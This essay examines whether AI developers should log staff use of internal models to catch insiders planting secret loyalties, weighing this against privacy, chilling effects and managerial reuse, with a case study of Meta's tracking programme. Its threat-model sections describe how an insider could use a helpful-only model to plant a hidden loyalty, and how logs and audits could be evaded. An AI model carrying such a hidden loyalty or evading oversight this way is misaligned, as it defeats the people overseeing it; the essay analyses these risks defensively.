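# Logging how AI company staff use AI models: employee privacy and the limits on workplace surveillance

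## What would be logged, and how could it check a power grab?

A usage log records how a person uses an AI model inside the company that develops it. It can hold as little as a name, a time and a model, or as much as every word the person typed and every file an AI agent changed on their behalf. Since 2025, some researchers have proposed that AI developers keep such logs to catch or deter an insider who uses the company's most capable models for a power grab, meaning an attempt by one person or a small group to gain illegitimate control over a company, a state or society. The same log also gives the employer a detailed account of an employee's working day. Whether a developer can guard against a power grab without creating a new tool for workplace surveillance depends on what goes into the log, who reads it and what rules those readers must follow.

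### Internal models and the insider

Staff at AI developers use their own company's models to write code, run experiments and build the next model, and they usually have a model well before the public does. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. It also reports that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws, internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before announcing the model.

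Some staff also work with helpful-only models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Developers have ordinary reasons to keep them. For example, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview in a trial of how much the model helps people with virology protocols, where refusals would have made its abilities hard to measure. But anyone with access to such a model has a very capable assistant that will not refuse to help with harmful tasks.

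Suppose the executive who runs model training at a large developer has access to an unreleased helpful-only model. Over six weeks, the executive asks it which parts of the training data no second employee reviews, has it write thousands of training examples in which a model quietly favours one individual, and asks how auditors look for hidden objectives. The executive then secretly adds the examples to the next model's training data. That model behaves normally in tests, goes on sale, and is used by ministries and armed forces. It has a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition, deliberately trained into it, to serve the interests of one person or group.

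### The proposal to log and review

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued for logging in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI. The paper is about how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state. The three researchers thought it very hard to plant a secret loyalty unnoticed in a prominent model of that time, because training took so much technical work by so many people. Once AI systems do most of that work, few colleagues are left who could notice, and a disloyal model can pass its loyalty on to the successors it helps build.

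The Forethought researchers list logging as one safeguard among many, along with models that refuse to help with a coup, real-time monitoring, and audits that search finished models for hidden objectives. Refusals and real-time monitoring work on one request at a time, and much of what a plotter needs looks like lawful work. There is no sharp line between planning to capture a government and lobbying, and searching for software flaws is the first step in both attacking a system and repairing it. The researchers therefore recommend that developers record internal use systematically and later review patterns of activity across many sessions, together with the user's role and duties.

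The last element matters most, because each of the executive's requests has an innocent explanation. Companies check their training data for gaps in review and prepare for audits. Safety researchers even build models with hidden objectives to test whether auditors can detect them, and a researcher doing this would leave almost the same log as the executive. To tell them apart, a reviewer needs a second file on what each person is supposed to be doing, which would show that the researcher has a project that colleagues know about and the executive doesn't. Together, the log and this file begin to look like a personnel record.

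Researchers who propose reviewing logs after the event concede that it helps much only when a plotter needs many bad answers from the model. If a reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of recognising any one suspicious session, a plotter who needs one session runs a 5 per cent risk of discovery, while a plotter who needs sixty runs a risk of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. This calculation overstates the second plotter's risk, since a cover story that fools a reviewer once will probably do so again. Planting a secret loyalty plausibly takes many sessions, so review is well suited to detecting it, provided that the reviewer reads the log before the model ships. Review is poorly suited to an AI system in command of weapons, because a single bad response might be enough for catastrophe. The researchers conclude that armed forces should not deploy AI systems until the systems are far more robust.

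Staff could also avoid the log by fine-tuning a model, that is, training it a little further for some task. Technical staff do this constantly, and any such run could remove a model's refusals. If someone made a private helpful-only model this way and ran it outside the company's usual interface, a log of that interface would not record its use. The Forethought researchers suggest logging all fine-tuning, or testing every model automatically after it, but admit that someone might game the tests when fine-tuning.

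### Four layers of record

"Logging" can thus mean very different things, and the differences matter as much to the employee as to the investigator. The invented entries below all concern the executive in the scenario, who appears as "user 4471".

**Metadata** is the thinnest layer: who used which model, when and with how much computing power, without the text exchanged.

> 3 November, 23:14 to 01:52. User 4471. Model: unreleased, helpful-only. 212 requests. 38 chip-hours.

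Metadata can show a reviewer that someone with mainly managerial duties is making heavy use of an unusually permissive model. It is also useful for detecting the quiet diversion of computing power to a private project, which senior people are well placed to arrange. It doesn't show what the model or the computing power was used for. But a few months of metadata can reveal a good deal about an employee, including late nights, slow weeks and absences.

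**Content** is the text of prompts and answers, and the actions an AI agent took for the user.

> Request 88. Prompt: "500 more examples in the same style. Vary the topics. Never use the name outright." Agent action: saved 500 files to folder mix-7.

The content of staff conversations with a model starts to reveal what they are using it for, and hardly anything else will when misuse resembles ordinary work. But logging that content also captures whatever else they typed, including researchers' half-formed ideas and embarrassing mistakes, and questions about an illness, a job offer elsewhere or a quarrel with a manager.

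**Activity on researchers' machines** covers what people do outside the model's interface: commands, file transfers, changes to code, training runs.

> Laptop of user 4471, 01:31. Copied folder mix-7 to the training-data store. Switched off second-person review for that folder. Deleted local copy.

The Forethought researchers mention this layer when discussing audits for secret loyalties, since traces on a local machine could help an auditor find one. It closes part of the gap left by private fine-tuning, and the entry above is far more incriminating than any prompt. It is also the most intrusive layer, because a recorder on a laptop captures more than AI work. Depending on how the company sets it up, it can record browsing, private messages and every pause in typing.

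**Flags and summaries** come from software that reads the other layers and reports what seems to matter.

> Week 45, user 4471: 3 of 19 sessions concern hidden objectives in models, and no project among the user's assigned duties matches them. Concern: high. Suggested step: human review.

Automated review means that no person has to read most employees' sessions, which would be too many for any team to read anyway. But each flag records a suspicion, if not an accusation, about an identifiable person, and most of these suspicions will be false. If a developer's staff hold 50,000 sessions a day and the software wrongly flags one innocent session in 10,000, it will raise five false alarms a day, or about 1,800 a year, at a company where there are very probably no plots. The Forethought researchers also warn that if a single centralised project audits its own models, the AI systems that carry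 out the audit might have secret loyalties. The same could be true of the AI system that reviews the logs.

### What developers log and disclose now

Outsiders know little about which of these layers companies keep. In its winter 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, included a safeguard that companies could tick if they logged all internal inputs and outputs and kept the logs for at least 30 days. One company ticked it, apparently the Chinese developer Z.ai; Anthropic replied that its safeguards vary with the product, the type of harm and the use. In the survey for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, only one company ticked the option, probably Z.ai again. Leaving the option unticked is weak evidence that a company keeps no logs. OpenAI left it unticked but described software that reads the full conversation history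 of its standard internal coding agents, including every user message, and raises an alert when an agent departs from the user's intent or may be breaking company policy. OpenAI built the software to monitor the agents, but doing so requires reading what staff write to them.

Delaney and colleagues proposed in April 2026 that developers tell regulators, in a confidential annex, how they use monitoring and logging to guard against insiders, because publishing this information would help a malicious employee evade detection. A California law already requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use and to do what they describe. A New York law with nearly the same wording takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the measures a developer describes.

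### Three purposes for one log

A developer can use the same log for three purposes. The most familiar is security, which means protecting the company from employees, contractors or intruders with stolen passwords who might copy a model, sabotage research or misuse the model for something like a cyberattack. Delaney and colleagues consider this kind of insider, possibly working with a foreign government or a criminal group. The company's own security staff are the natural people to read the log for this purpose, because their interests match the company's.

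Checking those in power reverses this arrangement, because the suspects now include the people who direct the company, who could use its models and computing power to carry out a power grab. Logs are of little use against them if the person reading the logs reports to them.

The last job is managing staff, which includes judging who is productive, who deserves more computing power, and whom to discipline or let go. This is not part of the case for logging, but any manager with access to an existing log could do it. Lawyers call this secondary use, meaning that a record collected for one purpose is used for another. If the midnight entry above had a junior researcher's code instead of the executive's, a security analyst would ask whether someone had stolen the researcher's password, and an overseer looking for a power grab would ask who had approved the work. A manager might just notice that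 a colleague got similar results from half as many requests.

### The suspects hold the log

The main difficulty is that the people the log should check usually run the company that holds it. The Forethought researchers say the gravest threat comes from insiders, "especially senior executives", who may already have the permissions they need or may demand them. A chief executive could insist on unmonitored access to the best models, citing productivity or legal risk. The legal concern has some merit, since a court may call for the logs as evidence. The executive could also shorten the retention period or choose who reviews the logs.

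Logging that exempts the company's leaders may well be worse than no logging. Forethought's researchers argue that people's reluctance to carry out illegitimate orders has always been a check on power, and they want secure channels for employees who report wrongdoing. Managers with access to a content log could see which employee had asked a model to help draft a complaint to a regulator. If leaders were exempt, the log would expose the people most likely to stop a power grab without recording the person attempting it.

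The researchers accept that a determined leader might dismantle many of their safeguards, but argue that they are still worth having. Some would be hard for one person to remove, because others inside or outside the company would be worse off without them and would resist. A safeguard that takes little of the research staff's time also leaves a leader without a good excuse for abolishing it. Their most persuasive argument is that a modest obstacle already in place could prevent most opportunistic attempts. Many leaders who would never set out to seize power might do so if they found they had the means, perhaps after a helpful-only model had pointed out that it would serve their aims.

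That argument holds for logging only if leaders' own sessions are logged from the start and someone outside their control can read the logs. The researchers therefore want developers to tell trusted outsiders, such as independent auditors and legislators from all major parties, who is using AI systems, for what and with how much computing power. Expecting someone to read the logs may make a chief executive hesitate to plot a power grab, but it may also discourage a junior researcher from many legitimate uses.

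## Does being logged change how researchers work?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful activity because someone is, or might be, watching them. Logging is meant to discourage plotters, but it could also discourage everyone else in this way. The effect is hard to measure because the log doesn't record prompts that researchers decided not to send. Lawyers, economists and psychologists have mostly estimated it by comparing how often people did something before and after learning they were being observed. They found that surveillance puts some people off reading and searching, though fewer than the more dramatic accounts suggested. Results from workplaces are mixed. Observation lowered output in a phone factory but was associated with higher sales in restaurants. None of these studies measured researchers at an AI developer, whose jobs are very different, so the results may not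 apply to them.

### Why people hold back

Legal scholars have proposed several reasons why innocent people change their behaviour. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, traces one of them, fear of punishment, to Frederick Schauer. Schauer argued in 1978 that people avoid lawful acts when they fear prosecution and don't trust the courts to recognise their innocence. Inside a company, a manager or security team takes the place of the court. The employee may lose access to a model, a promotion or a job, and the company usually needs far less proof than a prosecutor would.

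Other people expect no penalty but worry that someone will misread them. Penney draws on Daniel Solove, who pointed out that a record may leak or lead someone to label a person a deviant. Prompts are easy to misread because they record only part of the work. A reviewer who opens a session three months later sees a request for ways to fool an auditor, but not the earlier meeting where the team agreed to test its own audit.

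Solove also argued that surveillance makes people conform to what they imagine an observer expects, even if no one has threatened them. Heil (2026), in *Can My Boss See This?*, reports that office workers often ask that question in workshops on Microsoft's AI assistant, and that they rarely have anything dishonest to hide. At an AI developer, a researcher who conforms in this way might stop asking the model basic questions about an unfamiliar field, or stop using it to explore hunches that will probably come to nothing. Nobody would punish these uses anyway, so a promise not to discipline anyone might not persuade researchers to resume them.

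Safety researchers have reason to feel all of these pressures at once. To find out whether a model would help with a coup, they have to ask it to, in dozens of wordings, and note how far it goes. Reviewers are looking for exactly those prompts, so false alarms don't spread evenly across staff. The five a day in the previous section's example would hardly trouble the average employee, but if all five came from a team of ten people who study this kind of misuse, each of them would set off one every other day on average. Even if a reviewer cleared every alarm within the hour, the team might start to favour topics that set off fewer. Logging would then most discourage the research meant to show how a power grab could happen.

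### Reading and searching under surveillance

The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Ordinary people learned from them that government surveillance of internet use was already under way on a vast scale.

Penney picked 48 English-language Wikipedia articles whose subjects matched terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". People viewed these articles 81 million times between January 2012 and August 2014, and average monthly views were 19.5 per cent lower after the revelations than before. Penney then fitted separate trend lines for the months before and after the revelations, leaving out the article on Hamas, which drew huge traffic during two conflicts in Gaza. Monthly views had been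 growing by about 41,000 a month before the revelations, but they immediately dropped by just under 25 per cent and then kept falling by about 26,000 a month.

Some of that drop had nothing to do with terrorism, since traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 per cent in the same month. Penney therefore compared 30 of the articles that online raters considered most sensitive with articles about domestic-security agencies, which few people should be nervous about reading. Views of the sensitive articles dropped by 26 per cent and views of the agency articles by 19 per cent, a gap of seven percentage points. When Penney corrected for the tendency of each month's traffic to resemble the previous month's, the drops were 25 and 7 per cent, a gap of eighteen points. The estimated size of the effect thus depends a good deal on the statistical method. The evidence that there was an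 effect seems stronger, because with either method the long-term trend turned downwards for the sensitive articles and did not change significantly for the agency articles.

Marthews and Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014), studied the same event by tracking Google searches for 282 terms in eleven countries. They first asked raters to judge how sensitive each term was. Searches for the sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent, according to Penney. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who’s afraid of the NSA?* (2014), described the change as small but definite, and called the claim by some people on social media that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration".

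Surveys give higher figures. PEN America, a writers' organisation, found that 28 per cent of the American writers it surveyed had curtailed or avoided some online activity for fear of surveillance. That figure isn't directly comparable with a 5 per cent fall in searches, because a writer who avoids even one topic counts towards the 28 per cent. Penney also distrusts such surveys, since people tend to express more concern about privacy than they act on. A developer that only asked its staff whether logging had changed their habits would have the same problem.

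These studies are relevant because deciding not to look up an article is much like deciding not to send a prompt. The effect may be stronger inside a company, since an employee may work in the same building as the person who reads the log, whereas a Wikipedia reader was one of millions and had little reason to expect an official to take an interest. Other differences point to a weaker effect. Some employees have to test dangerous models as part of their job, while reading about dirty bombs was optional. Staff at a technology company probably also assume already that their employer can see its own systems, and a logging scheme announced in advance lacks the shock of a secret one being revealed. As a rough first guess, logging might reduce the most sensitive prompts by 5 to 20 per cent.

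### Watching people work

The most relevant study of experimentation at work took place in China, in the world's second-largest mobile phone factory at the time. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Bernstein placed observers among the workers on the production lines, where managers could see everyone. The observers found that workers had devised quicker ways of doing their tasks but hid them when managers were near. Bernstein then put curtains around a few of the lines. Output there rose by as much as 15 per cent, according to Thrive Global's *Improving the productivity problem in transparent businesses*. Bernstein concluded that privacy had let the workers experiment together without having to explain themselves.

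With the curtains up, the factory still counted the phones each line produced, but managers could no longer see how the workers made them. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping metadata on every team while letting very few people read content. The comparison is imperfect because a better way to fit a part raises the count within hours, whereas a research idea may take months to show results, so a developer might never notice the harm logging had done. Managers on a factory floor can also interrupt workers, which someone reading a log a week later cannot do.

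Across many workplaces, the average effect of monitoring on output is close to zero. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 63 studies covering 70 separate samples of people. It calculated a correlation between monitoring and each outcome, which is 0 if there is no link and 1 or −1 if the link is perfect.

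| Outcome | Samples | People | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | 3,258 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 8,194 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | 9,497 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and similar behaviour | 11 | 2,815 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

A correlation of 0.11 means roughly that if one monitored and one unmonitored worker are picked at random, the monitored worker will be the more stressed of the two 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring and stress were unrelated. That is a small difference, although Siegel and colleagues point out that people may work under monitoring for several hours a day over many years. The result for rule-breaking is surprising because employers install monitoring partly to prevent it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people who take monitoring as a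 sign of distrust retaliate against their employer. But most field studies did not randomly assign workers to more or less monitoring, so it is also possible that companies with unruly staff monitor them more.

Ravid, White and colleagues (2022) pooled 94 samples in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* and likewise found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. Monitored workers were more stressed whatever form the monitoring took.

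Results vary a lot around these averages. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance has a standard deviation of 0.10 across studies, which implies that it lies between −0.2 and 0.2 in nearly all settings. That range could include both workplaces like Bernstein's factory and workplaces where monitoring helps.

In *Cleaning House* (2015), Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee documented a case where monitoring helped. They studied 392 restaurants whose owners installed software that searched sales records for signs of theft by staff. Because the restaurants adopted the software at different times, they could compare those that had it with those that still lacked it. Theft fell, and revenue rose by about 7 per cent, far more than the thefts had cost. The change came mainly from the same waiters behaving differently rather than from thieves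 leaving. With less to gain from stealing, the waiters may have put more effort into selling. *The Invisible Eye?*, Bhave's study of call centres, found that staff handled calls better when they were electronically assessed more often.

The restaurant study is good evidence that monitoring can deter misconduct, as supporters of logging hope, since people who could cheat behaved better once software was checking. But theft from a till leaves a recognisable pattern that honest waiters don't produce, while a safety researcher who does the job well may produce the same pattern as a plotter. Sales are also much easier to count than good ideas. The meta-analysis by Siegel and colleagues has a similar weakness as a guide to research work, because most of its studies took place in call centres or laboratories. In one, undergraduates folded as many paper aeroplanes as they could. An average effect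 of zero on tasks like these is compatible with either a serious loss of originality among researchers or no loss.

### What makes monitoring more or less harmful

Ravid and colleagues found that workers have better attitudes towards monitoring that is open and less invasive. In an earlier version of their analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, they also reported that monitoring without an explicit purpose did not improve performance. Employers should probably explain why they monitor, but the evidence that an explanation reduces harm is weak. Siegel and colleagues found that the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.17 when people received no explanation and −0.09 when they were told that the purpose was to maintain performance. These estimates were too imprecise to tell apart, and those for stress pointed in the opposite direction.

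These comparisons also didn't involve monitoring for a purpose like preventing a power grab, which could affect people differently. A researcher who believes that is the reason for the monitoring may worry less about looking unproductive and more about looking like a plotter.

In the studies that Siegel and colleagues combined, monitoring that gave people feedback, letting them see what their employer saw, was linked to lower satisfaction (a correlation of −0.31, against −0.10 for monitoring without feedback) and more stress (0.27, against −0.02). However, the satisfaction figure with feedback rests on two samples from real workplaces, while all the samples without feedback came from laboratories, so the difference may have more to do with having a real job. The feedback was also typically about how much work a person had done, which is different from letting an employee check the log for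 errors or see who had opened it.

Monitoring may well do more damage when people have performance targets to meet. Its correlation with satisfaction was −0.25 when people had targets and −0.08 when they did not, though only two samples, with 120 people between them, had targets. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of research, adds that monitoring harms satisfaction more when employers use it to punish, and that it is associated with worse outcomes when it is continuous or unpredictable. A developer can easily keep targets out of a safety log, but making reviews predictable is harder, because someone planning wrongdoing could work around a review held on the first Monday of every month. The developer can still set predictable rules for opening a log.

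Laboratory research gives some support for letting staff help decide how they are monitored. In a simulation Bradley Alge described in *Effects of Computer Surveillance on Perceptions of Privacy and Procedural Justice* (2001), participants who had a say in the monitoring felt less invaded and considered the procedure fairer, as did those monitored only on activities relevant to the job. Alge measured how people felt, so it remains unclear whether a say in the rules would make anyone more willing to send an awkward prompt.

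### Work that moves off the record

People who are monitored can also keep working as before where they aren't being watched. The factory workers Bernstein studied used their quicker methods only when no manager was near, and bankers avoided monitoring by using private messaging apps. AI tools make this easy, since a person who dislikes using the logged model at work can open another one on a phone.

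Anthropic's *Working with AI* (23 November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its model Claude. Anthropic's economists found that when managers chose a workflow and automated it, staff often felt insecure and feared surveillance, and the company met resistance from the experts whose help it needed. Some of the resulting systems were fragile or were abandoned. TechRadar reports in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* that one executive spoke of a "panopticon effect", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

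*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes a supervisor who began each day with an AI-written report on every employee's workload and error rate, and could immediately ask why someone had slowed down in a particular hour. Elsewhere, staff avoided telling their employer that AI saved them ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. A legal assistant thought he was about to lose his job when two partners called him in to discuss his use of AI. They wanted to know how he used it to write such good letters, but he preferred to keep his methods to himself.

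Most of these people were protecting their time or an advantage over colleagues. Huxiu reports that only 1 per cent of the AI uses with a clear benefit gave staff more rest, so staff had little reason to be open about them. *The question behind AI panic* (Trattner, 2026) argues that workers hide such gains when working faster makes them look replaceable. Staff at an AI developer would have the same motive if their managers could read the log. The interviews show that fear and concealment occur, but not how common they are. Anthropic spoke only to companies that had kept using Claude, which it sells, and the monitoring they described was aimed at output, not serious misconduct.

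Surveys suggest that many workers conceal their AI use, but they do not isolate the effect of logging. Udinmwen (2026), in *Intentionally hide using AI*, reports that 66 per cent of office workers admitted to secretly using AI tools that their employers had banned. Some of them may simply prefer the banned tool. Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals and found that 70 per cent of those in creative work were managing how their peers judged their AI use, according to HackerNoon's *Anthropic Asked 1,250 People How They Really Use AI*. They were worried about colleagues, who have no access to any log.

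AI company researchers who avoid logging by taking sensitive questions to a rival's chatbot may disclose confidential work. The log also becomes a less reliable record of normal use, which a reviewer needs in order to recognise abnormal use. If half the safety team works through its ideas on other tools, an executive whose sessions look incomplete will not stand out.

A plotter can't move everything elsewhere, though. The executive in the previous section's scenario needed the company's own helpful-only model, or one about as good, and had to alter the company's training data. But the executive could have asked an outside chatbot how auditors look for hidden objectives, which was one of the most revealing requests in the log. Questions are easier to keep out of the log than actions such as copying files or switching off a review, so monitoring that relies on reading people's questions is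 easier to evade than monitoring that concentrates on what they do to models and data.

Staff who keep using logged models may start writing with the reviewer in mind. A safety researcher who has had to explain three alarms will probably begin the next session by stating the project, its approval and its harmless intent. Once everyone does this, someone planning misuse can do it too, and such statements lose what little value they had as evidence of innocence.

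Some AI developers are encouraging staff to record more of their work for reasons unrelated to security. In her Financial Times column *هل نريد حقاً أن تقف الآلات وراء ظهورنا في العمل؟* ("Do we really want machines standing behind us at work?"), Sarah O'Connor writes that Anthropic discourages work in unrecorded meetings and direct messages because it leaves the company's AI agents without up-to-date information. One employee kept receiving requests for T-shirts and mugs from agents that had found his name in an old document. O'Connor expects private conversations to continue anyway, gradually making the agents' information about the company less accurate. A reviewer who relied on the same records would have the same inaccurate information.

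### Which research would suffer

The closest evidence on AI company staff is Anthropic's study of its own engineers and researchers, which combined a survey, interviews and data from its coding tool. The study was about productivity, but it helps show where self-censorship is likely. Staff said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work, most often to fix errors in code and to understand existing code. Few people would hesitate to ask for help with a bug just because a reviewer might see the request, and staff who use the model for so much of their work could hardly stop using it.

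Total use would therefore probably change little after a developer introduced logging, and a company that looked only at the total might conclude that logging had no chilling effect. Any loss would be in the small number of sessions in which researchers study dangerous capabilities, criticize the company's plans, or ask questions that make them look foolish. A developer could look for this loss by introducing content logging team by team, much as the restaurants adopted their software at different times. Software could count each team's sessions by subject before and after the change and discard the text. The count would not show whether a researcher had given up a line of work or taken it to another tool, so the developer would also need to survey staff anonymously and allow for their tendency to overstate how much they care about privacy.

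## How do records kept for security become tools of management?

Researchers who avoid a logged model often worry about who will read the logs in the future. A developer may sincerely introduce a log to catch intruders and plotters, but a year later managers may be using it to decide whom to promote, even if nobody planned this.

### How a record acquires a second use

Suppose an AI developer keeps metadata on how all its staff use its models so that security analysts can spot stolen passwords. A year later it decides to cut a tenth of its jobs, and a director wonders which engineers have barely used the new models. Without the log, the director would have to ask each team leader, and some would want to know why. An analyst can use the log to produce a list in a minute. If no rule forbids the search and the analyst's boss works for the director, the director will probably have the list the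 same day.

Secondary use usually follows that course. A record exists, someone has a new question, the record is easy to read, and no rule or person prevents the new use. Most of the expense and effort of a log comes at the start, in software, storage and arguments with staff, so each later use seems to take almost nothing more. Layoffs, leaks, lawsuits and budget rounds are bound to raise new questions. The director may even have a reasonable case, since hearsay from team leaders isn't obviously a fairer basis for a layoff. Once a company keeps a log, its staff depend mainly on a rule against new uses or a person who can refuse them. European law has such a rule, called purpose limitation, and a company can also write its own.

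The volume of logs also used to give staff some protection. At two minutes each, the 50,000 daily sessions in the earlier example would take about 1,670 hours to read, which would require more than 200 full-time readers. In practice, the company would read only the sessions of people it already suspected. AI software can read every session, and can search the whole archive again whenever someone thinks of a new question, including one that an employee could not have foreseen when typing a prompt two years earlier.

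*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how practical this has become. It studies a Chinese medical-device company whose internal AI assistant stored the full text and time of every query from about 5,000 employees. The researchers linked the queries to personnel and sales records. They then had a language model sort each query as clearly related to work, weakly related, or personal and off-task, given the employee's position and department. Their averages imply that the model sorted roughly four million queries. On a sample of 1,000, its labels agreed closely with the majority view of three human readers, scoring 0.815 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

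Gong and colleagues did this for research, but a manager with the same log could run the same software and change the question to "Is this person looking for another job?" The answers would probably be less reliable, since people rarely state such plans, but the manager would still get a list of suspected job seekers.

### AI use as a measure of performance

So far, managers have mostly asked the cruder question of whether each employee uses AI enough. In spring 2025, the medical-device company began requiring 200 queries a month. It warned staff the first time they fell short and fined repeat offenders 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay.

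Large technology companies were soon tracking employees' AI use too, according to a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It*. Google had begun to consider AI use in some software engineers' reviews, at their managers' discretion. Microsoft's managers asked about it in performance discussions, and Salesforce had added a tracker of "AI fluency" to an internal dashboard in late 2025. Managers at Amazon's cloud division had a dashboard of engineers' AI use. AI use did not count in performance reviews there, but a person familiar with the matter said that managers considered who was "all-in on AI" when deciding on promotions. A promise that covers only reviews can therefore leave out promotions, which matter just as much to employees.

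The consulting firm Accenture told senior staff that they had to use its AI tools regularly to reach leadership positions (Das, 2026, *AI adoption now part of performance metric for tech-product firms*). *Adopt or Else* (Jordamøn, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the firm tracked their weekly logins. Meta, by contrast, told IT Brew that it bases reviews on the impact of AI tools, not on how much staff use them (*Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*, 2026). But a manager judging the impact of someone's AI use will probably start by looking at how much they use it.

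Rankings have also spread, and managers don't always start them. One Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked colleagues by how many tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) they used. It covered more than 85,000 people and displayed the top 250, according to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026). The employee took it down two days after the press reported on it, but Meta has a separate official dashboard for token use, and OpenAI also has a leaderboard. Amazon told staff that their token counts would not affect their reviews. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several told the Financial Times they feared managers were watching the numbers anyway, and that some ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings.

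All of these employers counted logins, queries or tokens, which are metadata. A developer that chooses not to log content, to protect its staff's privacy, therefore still holds the records that managers have been most eager to use. Metadata is also easier than content to turn into a ranking.

Judging staff by how much they use a model also makes the log less useful for security. When the medical-device company demanded 200 queries a month, 12 per cent of the employees who used the assistant submitted exactly 200. About 31 per cent of queries were repeated or off-task, and use surged towards the end of each month. After some branches lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30 per cent, and repeated or off-task ones accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall. Sales per salesperson rose by 7 per cent. Under the higher target, a security reviewer would have been looking for unusual behaviour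 in a log that staff had padded to avoid a fine. At a developer that ranks its staff by tokens, a reviewer might put an executive's 212 requests after midnight down to enthusiasm.

Employers may lose interest in rankings because heavy AI use is expensive, but they would still have the dashboards. By July 2026 some were changing their incentives because of this cost, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026).

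### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In April 2026 Meta told staff in the United States that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to teach AI agents to use computers as people do, not to serve as a safety log or look for misconduct. But Entrepreneur reported in *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* that the recorded applications included Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant. The software therefore captured some of what staff typed to an AI model.

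When an employee asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that nobody could on a work laptop. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), Meta promised to use the data only to train AI, and not in performance reviews. The same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when staff asked what kind of privacy review the programme had gone through, Bosworth answered that it was "the usual kind".

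Over the following weeks staff learned that the software recorded more than they had understood. Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters on 29 May that it covered more than 200 applications and websites and captured messages that colleagues abroad sent to American staff. One employee had examined the software's log files using Anthropic's Claude. She concluded that Meta had attached the programme to its existing data-security software, which gave the programme access to code changes, web addresses and anything staff copied and pasted. Other employees reproduced her analysis. Meta called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the details. Her post about the findings later disappeared, and Meta would not say whether it had taken the post down. If she was right, Meta had used its security software to gather material for a product.

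Meanwhile, staff were signing a petition that opposed the programme and warned of breaches. It eventually drew more than 1,800 signatures. On 2 June, Meta scaled back the programme somewhat. *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (Paul, 2026) describes a memo telling employees that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and could ask for an exemption. *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* (The Next Web) notes that the memo did not explain who would qualify for an exemption. The petition's supporters kept demanding that Meta scrap the programme.

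On 18 June Meta discovered that employees across the company could open data from its employee-tracking programme. A vice president said the company dealt with the problem within four hours, but the first fix did not hold, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. According to a security notice the following Monday, 45,000 database tables had been exposed. They held full prompts, private conversations and "people and performance data", WIRED reported in *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Bosworth, who had earlier assured a cybersecurity engineer that the data was "tightly controlled", acknowledged that the programme had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. Meta suspended the programme and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

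It is still unclear how useful the recordings were to Meta. In July a manager said the company had not used them to train its latest models, while Bosworth told staff they had been more useful than expected, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. In a leaked recording from the same month, Bosworth said the petitioners had made the company worse. When Mathur (2026) wrote *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* in mid-September, the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme resumed.

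None of these reports alleges that a manager used the data to assess anyone, so Meta may have kept that promise. But a promise about how managers would use the data didn't stop them from opening it. For at least part of June, managers could have looked up people on their teams, and a manager who had read an employee's private conversation couldn't simply forget it before that employee's next review. A similar promise about a safety log would have the same weakness unless the developer also restricted access and checked that the restriction worked.

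Meta also told staff that it had separated the recordings from identifying information so thoroughly that it could not find and delete one person's data. This gives employees limited protection when the recordings include private conversations, which often make it obvious who is speaking. A safety log would give them even less, because a reviewer who finds signs of a plot must be able to trace them to a named person.

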